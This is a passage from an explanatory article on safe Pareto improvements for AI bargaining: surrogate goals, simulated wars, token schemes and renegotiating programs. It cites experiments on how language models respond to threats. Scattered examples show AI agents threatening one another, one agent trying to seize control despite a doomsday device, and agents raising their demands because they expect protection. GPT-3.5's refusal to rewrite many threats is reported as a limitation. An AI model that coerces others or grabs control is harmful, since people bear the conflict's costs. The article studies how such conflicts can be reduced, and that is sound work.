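Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They generated scenarios with GPT-4, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each of the final 101 scenarios has an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its business directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn its own money.

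They compared four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- A three-step method asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
- A variant of this method used a model with extra training in rewriting the threats.
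- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught a model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.

The three-step method uses separate conversations, and the one that produces the decision mentions only an ordinary threat. This separation matters because a model that knows it faces a surrogate threat may reason that refusing will do no real harm.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method both matched the models' responses to ordinary threats closely, and far better than the single prompt did. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios where the models could prevent money from being burned but nobody was making a threat, it changed their decisions by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The single prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned before answering, and by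 more than 10 when they didn't.

The models were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how reliably current models would do this. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to adjust their prompts before they could test anything. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. That model also refused to rewrite many of the threats, so the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

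The experiment also tested only the Target, so no model played a Threatener that had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threat. The Target could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might also respond to negative advertisements with positive ones. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Simulated conflict

Two sides can also agree that if their negotiations fail, they will simulate a war and honour the result. Let d be the value of the prize, p the probability that A would win a real war, and c the damage the war would do to each side. In a real war, A's expected payoff is pd − c and B's is (1 − p)d − c. In a simulated war, A's is pd and B's is (1 − p)d, so each side is better off by c. If d is 100, p is 0.6 and c is 20, A's expected payoff rises from 40 to 60 and B's from 20 to 40.

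If the two sides agree on p, a lottery works equally well. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two parties who instruct their delegates to settle a territorial dispute this way. A simulation can help even if the two sides disagree about p. Suppose d is 100, c is 10, and A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning while B thinks its own chance is 60%. A expects 60 from war and B expects 50, so no division of the prize satisfies both. Each still expects to get 10 more from a simulated war than from a real one. They only have to agree that the simulation is accurate, although building it may require them to reveal military secrets.

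A simulation can also shift bargaining power. With the original numbers, B would accept any share above 20 to avoid a real war, so A might get nearly 80 by bargaining hard. If B knows that refusing leads only to a simulation, it can hold out for 40, so A may reject the arrangement. The Center on Long-Term Risk's version avoids this by having both sides commit to bargain as if the war would be real and to use the simulation only if they fail to agree.

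The Center mentions two historical precedents. One is single combat, in which champions fight in place of armies. The other is "counting coup", a custom among Native American peoples of the Great Plains in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy and getting away. Neither had a device that forced the losing side to accept the result.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals and simulated conflict are both safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in 2022. They studied players who have representatives play a game for them and cannot assign probabilities to how the representatives will play.

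Such uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether an agreement is an improvement. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes someone who can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give each of them $5. Which option is better for them depends on which equilibrium they would have reached in Chicken. A safe improvement avoids this question by matching every outcome of the old game with an outcome of the new one that is at least as good for everybody.

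Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which Player 2 has an extra option. Suppose two owners have AI systems play it for them:

| | Player 2: dare | Player 2: swerve | Player 2: concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1: swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

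Player 2 would never concede, because swerving is better for it whatever Player 1 does. But conceding would produce a total payoff of 8, and no other outcome produces more than 6.

The owners can use that opportunity by having their systems play with tokens. Each system secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and the owners bind themselves in advance to act on the result as follows:

| Player 1's token, Player 2's token | What happens | Old payoffs | New payoffs |
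|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is halfway between the old payoff and 5. The systems therefore face the same strategic problem, with smaller differences between the outcomes. For example, both games have an equilibrium in which each system dares one time in six. If the systems play both games the same way, neither owner can lose by switching, and each owner gets −2 instead of −9 when a negotiation fails.

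The owners don't have to agree about what is fair or what would have happened. Suppose each expects the other's system to swerve, and so expects a payoff of 5. Neither would accept a coin toss to decide who swerves, since its average payoff is only 3. But both can accept the tokens, because each still expects 5. They also don't have to reveal what they expect, which each would have a reason to misstate.

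This assumes that nobody chooses an option that is always worse than another, and that players treat games with the same structure alike. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), an earlier paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, states the second assumption formally. That assumption follows from standard game theory, but a language model that reacted to the size of a loss might dare more often when a collision meant losing 2 instead of 9, which could leave the owners worse off.

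In some games, payments between the players also can't make one better off without hurting the other. For example, if Player 2 cannot concede, every outcome except a collision produces a total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players sell an outsider a claim that pays 24 if both tokens are "dare". In that case, both players swerve instead of crashing and get 3 each, then each pays the outsider 12. Each ends up with −9, the same as in a collision.

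If the outsider expects each player to dare one time in six, the claim is worth 24/36, or two thirds. The players share this money whatever they write. The scheme works only if the outsider can't influence the game and the players can afford to pay, which would be difficult if the payment replaced a loss as large as the destruction of a country.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player to see how often improvements exist. Tokens combined with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods. Real disputes may have quite different payoffs from random games, so these results are better evidence of how the methods compare than of how often they would help in practice.

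### When each side would choose one for itself

An agent might still refuse a change that benefits everyone, for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this problem in games where players act through programs that read each other's code. Each player chooses the program that looks best given its beliefs about the other player. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the players need not be in equilibrium.

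In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, slot 2 reverses these values, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step to such programs:

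1. Each program works out what the two original programs would do against each other.
2. Each program names a set of outcomes that it would accept instead, all at least as good for both players. The set can depend on the other program's code.
3. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap.
4. If they don't overlap, the programs do what they would originally have done.

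Under the assumptions of the main theorem, each player will be willing to accept a fallback that gives every player at least as much as their worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Nobody therefore ends up worse off than if they had given in completely. In the scheduling example, the assistants who insist on different slots can at least agree on slot 3.

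The table also applies the result to our earlier games, assuming that the programs can use lotteries:

| Game | Payoffs if bargaining fails | Payoffs with the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | −10, −10 | −1, −1 |
| Threat game | −10, −2 | −5, 0 |

In Chicken, the fallback removes nine tenths of the loss. The drivers could achieve it with a lottery in which both swerve nine times in ten and crash otherwise. The guarantee is weaker when the players are dividing a prize, because a player who gives in completely may get nothing. It then rules out losses beyond the prize but may let the whole prize go to waste. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the players may have beliefs under which they never do better than this fallback.

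In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents demand 50% and 80% of a successor's values, and the second agent has a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both keep their demands but agree that if the demands conflict, each will try to seize control without using the device. They may still fight, but less destructively.

A player accepts the fallback because it has little to lose. The player's program does what it would have done anyway if the other program won't renegotiate, and otherwise the fallback is no worse for the player than the outcome it replaces. The fallback also doesn't reward the other side for refusing to give in, because it never gives that side more than giving in would have, unless the original outcome already did.

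This argument requires each player to be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or respond to the fallback by refusing other outcomes it would have accepted. The theorem also assumes that a player who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate.

The model also assumes that players can verify a great deal. Both players know all the payoffs, and each program can read the other's code exactly and recognise whether it renegotiates. A player must also be able to check what the other program would have done if the player had refused to take part. The players choose their programs independently, so neither can announce a commitment first. The Center says unpublished work suggests that this last condition may be unnecessary, but it has not yet checked this carefully.

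### Would protection encourage higher demands?

Just as people may take more risks when they are insured, agents may threaten more readily when they lose less from a failed threat. In the threat game without a fallback, the Threatener gains from threatening only if the Target gives in more than two times in seven. With the fallback in the table, the Threatener loses nothing if the Target refuses, so it gains if there is any chance that the Target will give in. It might therefore threaten a Target that it would otherwise have left alone, and the Target would get −5 instead of 0.

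The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that would prevent this. One is participation independence, under which an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the improvement, so the other side doesn't face higher demands because it took part.

Foreknowledge independence requires the agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent can meet the first condition without meeting this one. In the Center's example, an agent demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part. But it chose 60% because it expected the other side to take part, and would have demanded only 50% if it had known the other side would not.

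In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, participation independence holds automatically because the players choose their programs independently. The Threatener in our example could satisfy participation independence by always making the threat, but it would still violate foreknowledge independence if it made the threat only because it expected the Target to accept the fallback.

Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. One argument for requiring it is that some AI systems will refuse to take part in any improvement, so an agent that had raised its demands because it expected protection would be more likely to end up in a real conflict with them.

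If the condition is necessary, an agent should adopt a surrogate goal before it decides what to demand. It will then care about the threats it will face, which gives it a reason to keep its demands moderate. It would lack that reason if it set its demands first, knowing that it would later deflect threats to something worthless.

Even then, some agents may bargain harder against any agent that uses safe improvements, regardless of how it uses them. The Center also reports a flaw in DiGiovanni and colleagues' published program, which offers the fallback even to a program that renegotiates more aggressively. The Center expects that making the offer conditional would fix this, but has not confirmed it.

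### Choosing among improvements

Two sides may each prefer a different safe improvement, so the bargaining problem returns. In the version of Chicken with conceding, for instance, the owners could have divided the gains from conceding in other ways. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this, because their players can agree on the fallback without agreeing on anything better. The players also need the same rule for choosing among acceptable outcomes, but neither has a reason to prefer one rule to another, since each can adjust the outcomes it accepts.

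In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, payments made improvements more common but usually made it harder to choose one, because payments allow one player to gain at the other's expense. Improvements that change the goals of the players' representatives, as surrogate goals do, tended to cause less disagreement.

Another difficulty, raised by Oesterheld, is that a safe improvement may be better than the players' original strategies, but they could also abandon those strategies for something else. A Target that adopts a surrogate goal still gives in to some threats. If it could visibly commit to refusing all threats before the Threatener acted, it would get a payoff of 0 and have no need for a surrogate goal. But a surrogate goal leaves the Threatener no worse off, so the Threatener has less reason to resist it or to race to commit first.

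### Ruling out improvements too early

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements without being told to. Its 2026 agenda is mainly about what might prevent this. An AI system in a hurry might make a crude commitment, such as an irrevocable demand for 60%, before anyone has considered a safer version. Its developers could also block improvements by accident, for example by forbidding it to adopt even a surrogate goal without human approval, which might be unavailable in a crisis.

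If surrogate goals work only when agents adopt them before making other commitments, each commitment an agent makes first also reduces its chance of using one. But an agent that adopts one early has to choose it while knowing less about whom it will face and what they might threaten.

The Center plans to collect examples of such mistakes and turn them into a checklist for AI developers and AI systems. It also wants to persuade companies to keep these options open when doing so is cheap, for example by including good explanations of safe improvements in training data. It doesn't propose costly changes to how companies train their models.

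The Center also plans to test whether models can recognise a safe improvement, reason correctly about the other side's incentives, and tell which questions experts still dispute. Its agenda gives no measured results for current models. The Center expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes negotiations, and it is unsure how much it can learn about later models by studying today's. It warns that training models to avoid hasty commitments could make them too slow to adopt commitments that would protect them.
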